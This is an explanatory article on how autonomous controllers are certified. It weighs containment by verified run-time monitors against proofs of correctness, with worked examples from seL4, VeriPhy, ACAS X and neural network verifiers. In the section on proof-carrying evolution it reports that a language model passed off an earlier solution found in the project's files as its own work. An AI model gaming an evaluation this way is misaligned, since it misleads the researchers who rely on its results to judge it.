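# Certifying autonomous systems by containment or by proof of correctness

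## What it takes to certify an autonomous controller

An autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. Delivery drones, driverless cars and warehouse robots all do so to some degree. Before such a system may operate among people, an authority usually has to certify it. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with the regulations that apply to it, and note that the judgement is legal rather than scientific. The body relies in turn on standards, documents in which panels of experts set out how an applicant can show compliance. A certificate of safety is the resulting permission to operate within stated limits, on the strength of stated evidence. (Mathematicians also use "certificate" for an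 object whose checking proves a property. Such an object can form part of the evidence, but it is not the permission.)

Engineers disagree about what evidence should be required to certify a controller that is a neural network or another program too complex to verify fully. Some want proof that the software always behaves correctly. Others favour containment, which means keeping the system within safe limits using safeguards that do not depend on its main software being correct.

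### A cart and an obstacle

Suppose a robot cart is carrying goods down a straight warehouse aisle and a crate stands in its way. The cart's controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors and brakes. Every T seconds, it reads the camera and wheel sensors and sets an acceleration, anywhere from full braking at b metres per second squared to a maximum forward acceleration of A. The motors hold that command until the next reading. The main controller, which normally commands the cart, is a neural network. Its behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights that training has adjusted to fit recorded examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer.

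A state is a list of the quantities that determine what the cart can do next. A first model needs only the distance d to the crate and the speed v. It leaves out the grip of the floor, the weight of the load and the chance that somebody pushes the crate. Each omission becomes an assumption, a condition on sensors, physics or surroundings that must hold for a guarantee to apply to the real cart.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. The cart's specification might require the cart never to touch the crate while moving, to reach the loading bay, to brake gently enough that the load stays put, and to give way to people. Complete correctness means meeting the whole specification in every case it covers. The narrower safety problem is to determine for which pairs of d and v the network may go on choosing commands, given that nothing else can intervene for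 the next T seconds.

### Grading software by the harm it could do

In aviation, the amount of evidence required depends on the harm a failure could cause. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on its safety rule for large aeroplanes, classifies failure conditions by their effects and assigns each class a tolerable average probability per flight hour. The class also determines the level of the software involved, from A to E.

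| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
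| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some extra routine work | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one per ten million hours for all such accidents together. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that it is not a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the target is also not sufficient, because no single failure may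 lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not help an applicant if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no trial before approval can observe such a rate directly. Engineers could once characterise simple equipment completely by testing it. The FAA explains that in complex, integrated systems, testers may be unable to determine all the states, or there may be too many tests to run. Applicants rely instead on design-time assurance, which is evidence, gathered before operation, that developers specified, built and checked a component to a required standard.

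The usual guideline for software is DO-178C. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* says that DO-178C contains objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been satisfied. The software's level depends on its worst credible failure, according to Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, and higher levels have more objectives. The previous edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D (Rushby 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*).

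Rushby noted that this scheme expresses tolerable failures as rates, but its objectives all concern correctness, and Level A merely has more of them. He asked why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. His answer is that the evidence supports confidence that the software contains no fault that could ever make it fail in operation. The remaining doubt is the software's probability of imperfection. Rushby was sceptical that Level A reduces this doubt to anything like one in a billion, because several incidents had involved software with far less than a billion hours of service, which suggested a failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse.

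### Why learned controllers fit badly

DO-178C depends on tracing, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes for Level A. Each system requirement is traceable forward through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code and test cases, and each piece of source code is traceable back to a requirement. Code that doesn't trace to a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works. If a programmer had written a rule for the cart, such as "brake when the crate is closer than two metres", an auditor could find the requirement, the line of code and the test.

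A neural network's source code is a general routine for multiplying and adding, and its behaviour depends on weights that no requirement mentions. Certification is difficult because nobody can say which weights satisfy which requirement. Zietsman quotes a European Union Aviation Safety Agency report on this point: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." Zietsman also blames non-determinism, which is less convincing for vehicles. A language model that samples its output may answer the same question differently twice, but a control network with fixed weights normally returns the same command for the same readings.

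Measures of test coverage lose much of their value for the same reason. At Level A, testers derive tests from the requirements and check that those tests thoroughly exercise the branches of the code. Rushby points out that this also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the branches and exposes code that can never run. With a network, a few runs may execute nearly every line of code but reveal very little about how the cart will behave in the next aisle.

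The working habits of machine-learning teams also clash with aviation standards. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, contrast the teams' data-driven loops with the standards' documented phases and gates. They report that learned components have fitted the conventional process up to Level C in selected applications, such as runway sign recognition. Standard verification methods do not suffice at higher levels, which apply to a controller that can fly an aircraft into the ground.

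An adaptive controller is harder to certify because it keeps learning in service, so the evidence gathered before operation describes a controller that has since changed. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the single yes-or-no decision with a series of decisions. Regulators would first permit a few uses in restricted settings, then widen the permission as tests and supervised service supplied evidence. Engineers call the permitted conditions, such as place, speed and weather, an operational design domain.

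### Three questions about a safety claim

People who argue about proof and containment often have different claims in mind. It helps to ask three things of any claim.

A proof of correctness can cover a controller's whole specification or only one property. For ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, researchers have proved ten chosen properties of early neural networks. Christensen and colleagues covered the whole specification for a simplified version of the task, using a table that gives the right advice at every point on a grid of encounters. They ran the network at every point and stored the table's answer wherever the network got it wrong, so the network and stored answers together match the table at every grid point. Few controllers come with such a table, and the table itself still has to be right. Rushby found from incident reports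 and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software stem from improper requirements and none from programming errors.

A claim about a controller can be certain or probabilistic. One might prove that the cart never touches the crate as long as its brakes deliver b, or estimate from trials that it touches it in at most one approach in ten thousand. The second claim is about the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a component fails in a randomly chosen situation that requires it. Both claims are bounded guarantees, meaning that a stated property holds under stated conditions or fails with at most a stated probability.

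Proofs can also cover probabilities. Bakirtzis and colleagues imagine a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless link, while a delivery robot moves around below. Given the chance of losing the link, one can prove an upper limit on the chance that the drone lands on the robot. But concrete buildings weaken the signal, so a limit calculated for a suburb does not carry over to a city centre, however rigorous the proof.

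A safety claim can be about the controller or about the system around it. Worn brakes can make a cart dangerous even if its network is flawless, and a cart with a bad network can be safe if something else applies the brakes in time. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make this distinction between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They think the effort to make the AI itself trustworthy is misdirected, and would treat learned parts as untrusted black boxes that something outside must check.

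The most common way to contain an autonomous controller is run-time assurance. A verified monitor watches the system in operation and decides whether the main controller may keep acting. If not, a verified backup, called the recovery controller, takes over. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues warn in *ASTM F3269*, an account of the aviation standard of that name, that readers easily mistake run-time assurance for a means of certifying complex controllers. It keeps the operation safe, but the main controller may remain uncertified.

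Containment usually relies on proof, so "proof or containment" is a poor description of the choice. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the parts that bound a function need the same assurance level as the function, so a main controller with a Level A job needs a Level A monitor and a Level A recovery controller. Containment reduces what has to be proved. For the cart, the proof concerns a short braking rule and five quantities (d, v, A, b and T) instead of millions of weights, and it has to establish only one property.

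### The argument for containment

The argument rests on six premises.

1. Nobody can specify and prove everything that an autonomous controller must do. Bakirtzis and colleagues make the first half of this claim about "open world" settings such as public roads.
2. Testing alone cannot show the failure rates that authorities demand.
3. Engineers can prove that a small container keeps the system in a safe set, meaning the states from which some available action can keep the system out of harm indefinitely.
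4. The container can detect in time that danger is near.
5. An acceptable recovery action is always available.
6. The combination of main controller and container is reliable enough to earn certification credit, which is an authority's acceptance of it in place of evidence that it would otherwise require.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why anyone would accept less than complete correctness. The other premises must all hold at once, because a perfect braking rule is useless to a cart that detects the crate too late. Nagarajan and colleagues turn premises 4 and 5 into a design procedure. At each operating point of the main controller, the designer checks whether some monitor can catch the controller's misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the larger system safe. If either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation at that point.

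In support of premise 6, Rushby observes that monitors can be very simple, so ordinary software assurance, perhaps with formal proof, could plausibly give real confidence that they are free of faults. Such a monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which is often less serious.

### The case against it

Advocates of proving the controller correct can reply that the container also needs proof and may not stay small. The cart's braking rule takes d as an input. If d comes from a camera, a second neural network probably computes it, and the proof of the rule does not cover that network. Bloomfield and Rushby favour external guards but accept that a guard may itself have to use AI where perception is involved. They ask that the guard differ from the software it guards.

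Recovery can also do harm. Full braking may throw the cart's load across the aisle or cause the cart behind to hit it, and a conventional fixed-wing aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. False alarms create these risks when there is no danger to avoid. Nagarajan and colleagues also warn of chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth between the main and recovery controllers. A very cautious monitor can avoid most of these problems, but then the cart does little work. A cart that never leaves its bay satisfies the safety property but fails the rest of its specification, so it could not be proved completely correct.

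Finally, proof is getting easier. Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks, could handle only small ones, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. Methods that calculate the range of outputs a network can reach have since extended what engineers can check, although Christensen and colleagues cite a collision-avoidance comparison in which no tool was both complete and scalable. This progress weakens the part of premise 1 about proof, but does less to weaken the part about specification. Before anyone can prove that the cart gives way to people, somebody has to define exactly what giving way means.

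## Proving a whole controller correct

To prove a whole controller correct, an engineer has to connect a specification, written in logic, to machine instructions by way of a model and code. The model describes how the controller behaves and, if it moves a vehicle, how the vehicle responds. The engineer has to prove that the model meets the specification and that the code refines the model, meaning that the code can do only what the model allows. The compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, must also be shown to preserve the code's meaning. Even a flawless proof of the cart's braking rule doesn't guarantee that the cart will brake correctly if a programmer typed "less than" where the rule has "greater than", or if the compiler mistranslated the comparison.

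Researchers usually build such chains with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. People or other programs can write the proof, and only the small core of the assistant that checks it has to be trustworthy.

### An operating-system kernel proved down to its machine code

The best-known chain is for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single fault can damage everything else on the computer. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes three versions of the same kernel. The first is an abstract specification, which states what each request to the kernel does. The second is an executable specification, generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is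 the C code that programmers compile and run.

The scheduler, which decides which task runs next, illustrates refinement. In the abstract specification, it may pick any task that is ready or leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues in order of priority. The C code does the same by following and changing pointers. To prove that one version refines another, the researchers define when a detailed state matches an abstract one. They then show that for every step the detailed version can take from a state that matches an abstract one, the abstract version has a permitted step that ends in a matching state. By induction on the number of steps, every run of the C code matches a run that the abstract specification permits.

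Matching the steps took about 20% of the effort in proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one. The other 80% went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every request, for example, that every link in a two-way list points back correctly. Even an invariant about one list depends on the whole kernel, because any stray write to memory could break it.

One way to rule out compiler errors is to prove the compiler correct for all programs, as researchers did with CompCert, a C compiler. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), about 6,000 of CompCert's 42,000 lines are the compiler and 32,000 are the proof. The seL4 team instead used an ordinary compiler and checked its output. Their tools translate the machine code into logic and use automatic solvers to help prove that it behaves as the C code specifies. The team found no genuine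 compiler faults, but they no longer had to assume that the compiler had translated their code correctly.

Once the chain exists, some further properties take little extra work to prove. The team proved that a program cannot alter data it has no right to change. This took only about seven person-months because they could work on the abstract specification, and refinement ensured that the result also held for the code. Confidentiality was harder to prove because, when a specification permits several outcomes, the one the code produces could depend on a secret and so reveal it. The researchers first had to remove such choices from the specification.

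The proof still assumes that the hardware works and that the start-up code, hand-written assembly code and cache management are correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the original C proof covered 7,500 of 8,700 lines. Timing needed a separate analysis to find an upper limit on how long each request can take, and the cart would need a timing analysis too.

### The price of the proof

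Klein and colleagues recorded or estimated the labour in person-years, one person-year being a year's work for one person.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Check of the machine code against the C code | 2 |
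| Proof that programs cannot alter data without permission | 0.6 |
| Proof of confidentiality, with the changes it required | 3.4 |

The kernel and its correctness proof cost about $362 per line of code. The team estimated that a similar kernel would cost $127 per line now that the tools exist, but they did not build one to check. They compared this estimate with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification, which demands less than their proof.

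Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The work of proving software correct rises steeply with the size of its specification. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes studies of seL4 in which proof length grew with the square of the length of the property being proved, and effort grew in proportion to proof length. Doubling a specification therefore roughly quadruples the work. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), an account of an operating system built on seL4, recommends small modules with narrow interfaces that engineers can verify separately. If the square law held exactly, dividing a specification equally among ten modules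 would cut the total work to a tenth. This is good advice for conventional software, but a trained network doesn't divide into modules with specifications of their own.

Changing verified code can also require a lot of proof work. One new feature changed less than 5% of seL4's code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. By contrast, a request that combined several existing ones took a day to write and about a week to prove. Revising a controller every month would be practical only if most changes were like the second one.

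Perhaps for these reasons, roboticists seldom build such chains. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers and found theorem proving in 18. Model checking, in which a program searches all the states of a simplified model, appeared in 130. It requires much less labour, but its result applies to the simplified model, and someone still has to show that the code matches that model.

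### Carrying a proof about motion into a robot

A kernel's specification describes bits in memory, while a vehicle's describes distances and speeds, which change continuously as the software makes decisions at separate moments. Systems that combine continuous change with separate decisions are called hybrid systems, and KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for them. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a robot approaching an obstacle. This robot is simpler than the warehouse cart because in the model it can change speed instantly.

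Let d be the distance to the obstacle, V the top speed and T the longest time between decisions. If d is at least TV, the controller may choose any speed v from 0 to V. It may also stop at any time, and must do so when d is smaller. Between decisions, d shrinks at rate v. The theorem reads:

d ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 and T ≥ 0 → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star means any number of repetitions. So if the robot starts on the right side of the obstacle, it stays there no matter how long it drives or which permitted speeds it chooses.

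The proof uses one invariant, d ≥ v(T − t), where t is the time since the last decision. It means that the remaining distance d is always at least as large as the distance the robot can travel before its next decision.

- At the moment of decision, t is 0. A robot that stops needs only d ≥ 0. A robot that drives needs d ≥ vT, which follows from d ≥ TV and v ≤ V.
- While the robot moves, both sides of the inequality shrink at the same rate, v, so the inequality stays true.
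- Since t never exceeds T, the right-hand side is never negative, and neither is d.

This covers every controller that obeys the rule, even one that does no work, like the cart that never leaves its bay.

VeriPhy extends the theorem to machine code. It generates a program that tests each proposed speed against the rule and substitutes a stop if the test fails. The theorem is about real numbers, which a computer cannot store exactly, so the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for each quantity as 32-bit integers. If the limits are too far apart to settle a comparison, the program treats the test as failed. A verified compiler then produces the machine code. The researchers must still trust the cores of two proof assistants, a hand-written parser, the arithmetic solvers, and the separation in memory between the generated program and the rest of the software.

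They tested the result on a small wheeled robot that started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove at up to 25 centimetres per second. One controller deliberately sped up near the obstacle. The generated program overrode it about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare. The program also checks the robot's sensor readings against the motion assumed in the model. If the obstacle rushes towards the robot, the readings stop matching and the program raises an alarm, but the theorem no longer applies and the robot can only try to stop.

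The speeds came from an external controller that nobody had proved correct. VeriPhy verifies only a monitor and a fallback, so it is an instance of containment, even though it provides one of the most complete chains from a theorem about motion to machine code. The same logic can describe a main controller in full, but only if somebody can write the controller down in a form short enough to reason about.

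### Checking a real aircraft system against a theorem

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA developed for large aircraft, tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. Its core is a large table of scores for possible advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that direct verification would involve at least half a trillion cases, which is too many to attempt.

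So researchers instead worked out a safe region for each advisory, a set of relative positions and speeds from which they proved that a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a collision. Their model surrounds an aircraft with a cylinder, shaped like a hockey puck, that the other aircraft must not enter. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) notes that the early proofs also assumed that the aircraft close on each other at a constant horizontal speed and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed.

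The region can be described as the situations in which the aircraft will be far enough apart at every future moment. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that this description makes the intent clear and the proof simpler, but that a computer cannot check it efficiently because it refers to every future moment. A second description is a longer formula that uses only the current positions and speeds, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. A proof that the two descriptions are equivalent lets engineers compare the real table's advice with the theorem.

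Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues checked the advice of a development version of ACAS X against regions in which they had proved that advice safe, and published the results in 2017. They found encounters in which the advice fell outside its safe region, so a pilot who followed it exactly could still have come too close to the other aircraft. Some of these mismatches are harmless because the system can issue new advice a few seconds later, so the researchers also proved regions that allow for a later correction.

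The theorem gave engineers particular encounters to examine, where before they had only a vague worry about a huge table, but it did not make ACAS X correct. The 2021 work relaxed the assumption about the intruder by treating the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. This matters because a real intruder may turn or climb at the wrong moment.

### Bugs in verified systems

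A chain can also fail where a proved part meets an unproved one. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered.

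This is good evidence for proof where it applies. It also shows the risk at the boundaries of what was proved, since several of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. One tool could report success when the prover it relied on had crashed. A robot has the same kind of boundary wherever sensor readings enter the software and commands leave it. In VeriPhy, the user writes the driver that reads the distance sensor, and the proof assumes that the driver reports the true distance.

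### What nobody can decide and what nobody can state

A particular program can be proved correct. The seL4 team, for example, proved that every request to their kernel finishes. Some people conclude from the theory of computation that such proofs are impossible for autonomous software, but the theory's limits apply only to a single method that must work on all programs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

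Developers also choose which programs to write. The seL4 team allowed interruptions only at a few fixed points and checked all arguments before changing anything, partly to make the proof manageable. A certifying authority can refuse any controller submitted without a proof. Undecidability rules out a tool that always finds the answer by itself, so any given tool will fail on some correct controllers, and people may have to supply the invariants.

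The harder obstacle is specifying what to prove. A kernel serves other programs, and its specification can list every request and its exact effect. Even for a kernel, Klein and colleagues concede that nobody can fully prove they built the right system, because "the mental concept of 'the right system' is not a formal one."

"Drive well" is much harder to state in logic. Suppose the cart must keep two metres from people. In an aisle 1.8 metres wide, it must stop whenever somebody walks up to it, even if it is blocking the way out. An engineer can add an exception for exits, and another for a person who has fallen beside the cart, but there is no clear point at which the list is complete. People also disagree about how much delay a little extra distance is worth. One could define good driving as whatever a panel of drivers approves in recorded situations, but a proof would then not cover situations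 the panel never saw.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless proposed extending this kind of proof to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The robot above is a simple example, with the equation for d as its world model and d ≥ 0 as its specification.

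Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis pointed out in 1979 that what people want from a program starts out informal, so the step to a formal specification must also be informal and cannot be proved. For "do not harm anyone", that step is very large. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification need not capture everything people value, since it can cover a narrow task and err on the side of caution by forbidding some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. This is a fair answer for a cart that must not hit a crate, but the proof then covers only the harms that somebody thought to list, so it does not establish complete correctness.

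Andrew Dickson criticized the reliance on a world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers that worry people most involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model accurately enough or measure in enough detail. Supporters answer that the proposed guarantee is relative to a model, and that the model can be crude as long as it allows for everything the real world might do.

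That works when the possibilities have useful limits. An engineer who doesn't know exactly how a person will walk can assume any speed up to a sprint. No comparable limit is known for how a population will respond to a persuasive message, and if the model allows every response, no useful system will satisfy the specification. The proposal is therefore most convincing for machines whose surroundings engineers can already describe, such as some vehicles and robots.

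### Whether AI has made proof cheap

Supporters of the proposal also expect AI to do much of the work. Models used to be poor at writing proofs. On Verina, a benchmark that requires code, a specification and a proof, the best model in the published results proved 4.9% of tasks in one attempt without feedback from the proof checker. Agents that can run the checker and fix their mistakes have since produced far larger proofs.

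*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof for xv6, a small teaching operating system, which researchers verified with AI agents. The kernel part of the proof has 724,667 lines, compared with about 200,000 for the original seL4 proof. Of the xv6 kernel lines, 445,970 are proofs of individual functions. Another 263,801 lines cover programs that run on the kernel, including the one that reads the user's commands.

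Line counts in different proof languages are only roughly comparable, and length doesn't make a proof better. Still, an amount of proof that once took a specialised team years no longer looks prohibitive. The proof assistant checks the proof, so people can skip most of it, but someone still has to read the final theorems and the definitions they depend on to make sure the right statement was proved. AI has reduced the work of proving a statement far more than the work of deciding whether it is the right one. The xv6 development has 127,841 lines on what applications must do, including which text should appear on the screen.

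The xv6 agents verified an existing design, whereas *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to help find new controllers that come with proofs. It covers three spacecraft tasks: docking under a speed limit, pursuing a target that tries to escape, and controlling which way a craft points. A model or a classical search method proposes numbers for a controller of fixed form, together with a certificate in the mathematicians' sense. For docking and pursuit, an exact checker decides whether a proposed design qualifies. For pointing, the search uses approximate arithmetic and an exact check follows. The best designs also receive proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

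For docking, the state z has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, and the controller sets the thrust to Kz, where K is a table of eight numbers. The certificate is a function V(z) that acts like a distance from the docked state. The checker confirms three things.

- V shrinks at every one-second step by at least a fixed factor ρ, which is less than 1. After n steps it is therefore at most ρⁿ times its starting value.
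- Every planned starting state has V no greater than some level c, and every state with V up to c obeys the speed limit. Since V never grows, the craft obeys the limit at every later step.
- V is at least α times the squared size of z, for some positive α. So once ρⁿc is no more than αr², the craft is within the docking tolerance r and stays there.

The smallest such n is a guaranteed docking time, which the search is meant to reduce. The median guaranteed time was 38.5 steps with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 38 with its GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 52 for the best standard classical method. But a classical optimiser that also tuned the certificate reached 40, and no difference was detected between it and either model. Most of the models' advantage therefore seems to have come from tuning the controller and certificate together, which doesn't require a language model.

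More importantly, checking controllers during selection worked much better than checking them afterwards. When the checker guided selection, 515 of 10,120 new docking proposals earned certificates. Without it, none did, and later attempts to certify 9,399 of the resulting controllers succeeded for only two. The seL4 team had likewise designed their kernel for proof from the beginning. An applicant who trains a controller for performance and then seeks a proof may find that the chosen method cannot supply one.

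The checker also made it unnecessary to trust the proposer. In one trial run, a model found an earlier solution among the project's files and submitted it as its own. This spoiled the comparison between methods but did not affect the certificate's validity. Reviews found a more serious problem in the checking itself. The original audit of the proof logs could be made to accept a proof of a false statement, so the researchers replaced it.

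Jain and colleagues list what their guarantees leave out:

- They hold at the sampling moments and say nothing about the motion in between, or about where the simplified orbital equations stop being accurate.
- They depend on how the model treats thrust within a step. When the researchers instead held the thrust constant over each step, all 24 docking and pursuit designs they examined kept a certificate, but for the six tightest pursuit designs the guaranteed capture radius grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7.
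- For docking and pursuit, they cover sensor noise and rounding only within stated limits, and the limit on rounding error is an assumption. Sensor bias is not covered, nor is any noise in the pointing task.
- The researchers checked docking with limited thrusters only after the search, and the speed-limit guarantee does not extend to that case. The pursuit guarantee assumes that the pursuer has unlimited thrust.
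- Lean can confirm a theorem but not that the theorem is the one the mission needs.

The docking controller also has only eight numbers, whereas the cart's network has millions of weights. Proof-carrying evolution avoids this difference in scale by using the language model only during design and leaving it on the ground. This works for a docking manoeuvre, which a simple formula can control, but not for a task such as recognising a crate in a camera image, for which nobody has a formula to tune.

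## Proofs about neural network controllers

A trained network is a formula too, though a very long one, so engineers can prove things about it even when nobody could have written it by hand. Usually they prove that for every input in a stated region, the output stays in a stated range. For the cart, they might prove that the network always commands braking when the distance is under two metres and the speed is over one metre per second. Such a theorem covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. But it applies only to a single command and doesn't establish where the cart ends up.

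### Bounding a small network by hand

Most networks that engineers verify are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

Suppose x measures how far the cart has drifted from the middle of the aisle, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and a network with two neurons decides how hard to brake:

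h₁ = max(0, x)  h₂ = max(0, −x)  y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, because harder braking would throw the load. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. This puts their sum, y, between 0 and 2, a range too wide to prove the 1.5 limit.

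The true maximum is 1. For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval bounds allow y = 2 because they treat h₁ and h₂ as independent, even though both depend on x.

Splitting each neuron into its on and off cases recovers the lost information:

- If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, x is positive and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If h₁ is off and h₂ is on, x is negative and y = −x, which is also at most 1.
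- If both are on or both are off, x can only be 0, and so y = 0.

So y is at most 1 in every case, and the engineer has a proof. But while two neurons gave only four combinations, n neurons give 2ⁿ, so a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. The best current tools calculate linear bounds like these first. They then split only the neurons that could still be on or off, or cut the input region into smaller pieces and start again on each.

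*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if it confirms only true properties, and complete if it confirms all of them. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since they could not confirm a true limit of 1.5. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but finds that they work well in practice.

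### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver of the same name that tries to prove a property of a neural network by searching for a counterexample. The solver takes the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the negation of the desired property, and searches for values that satisfy them all. If it shows that none exist, the property holds.

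Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex lets a neuron's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency. It splits a neuron into cases only when repairs aren't enough, and often it doesn't need to. Katz and colleagues reported that Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

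The problem is also NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. This is because, given any list of conditions on true-or-false variables, one can build a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of the variables meets every condition. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore quickly decide whether any such list can be satisfied. Real controllers are seldom built this way, so the result doesn't show that any particular one is hard to verify.

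Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ten properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Five inputs describe the encounter, and five outputs score the possible turns. Later work checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In the original tests, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

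### The verification competition

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Solving a problem means either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

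The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
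| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty depends more on how many neurons could be either on or off within the region than on the number of parameters, which is a poor guide. For the image networks, the region is usually a box around one photograph. Each pixel may become slightly brighter or darker, and the network's answer must stay the same. In some of the VGG16 problems, only one pixel may change, so most of the network's neurons stay fixed on or off.

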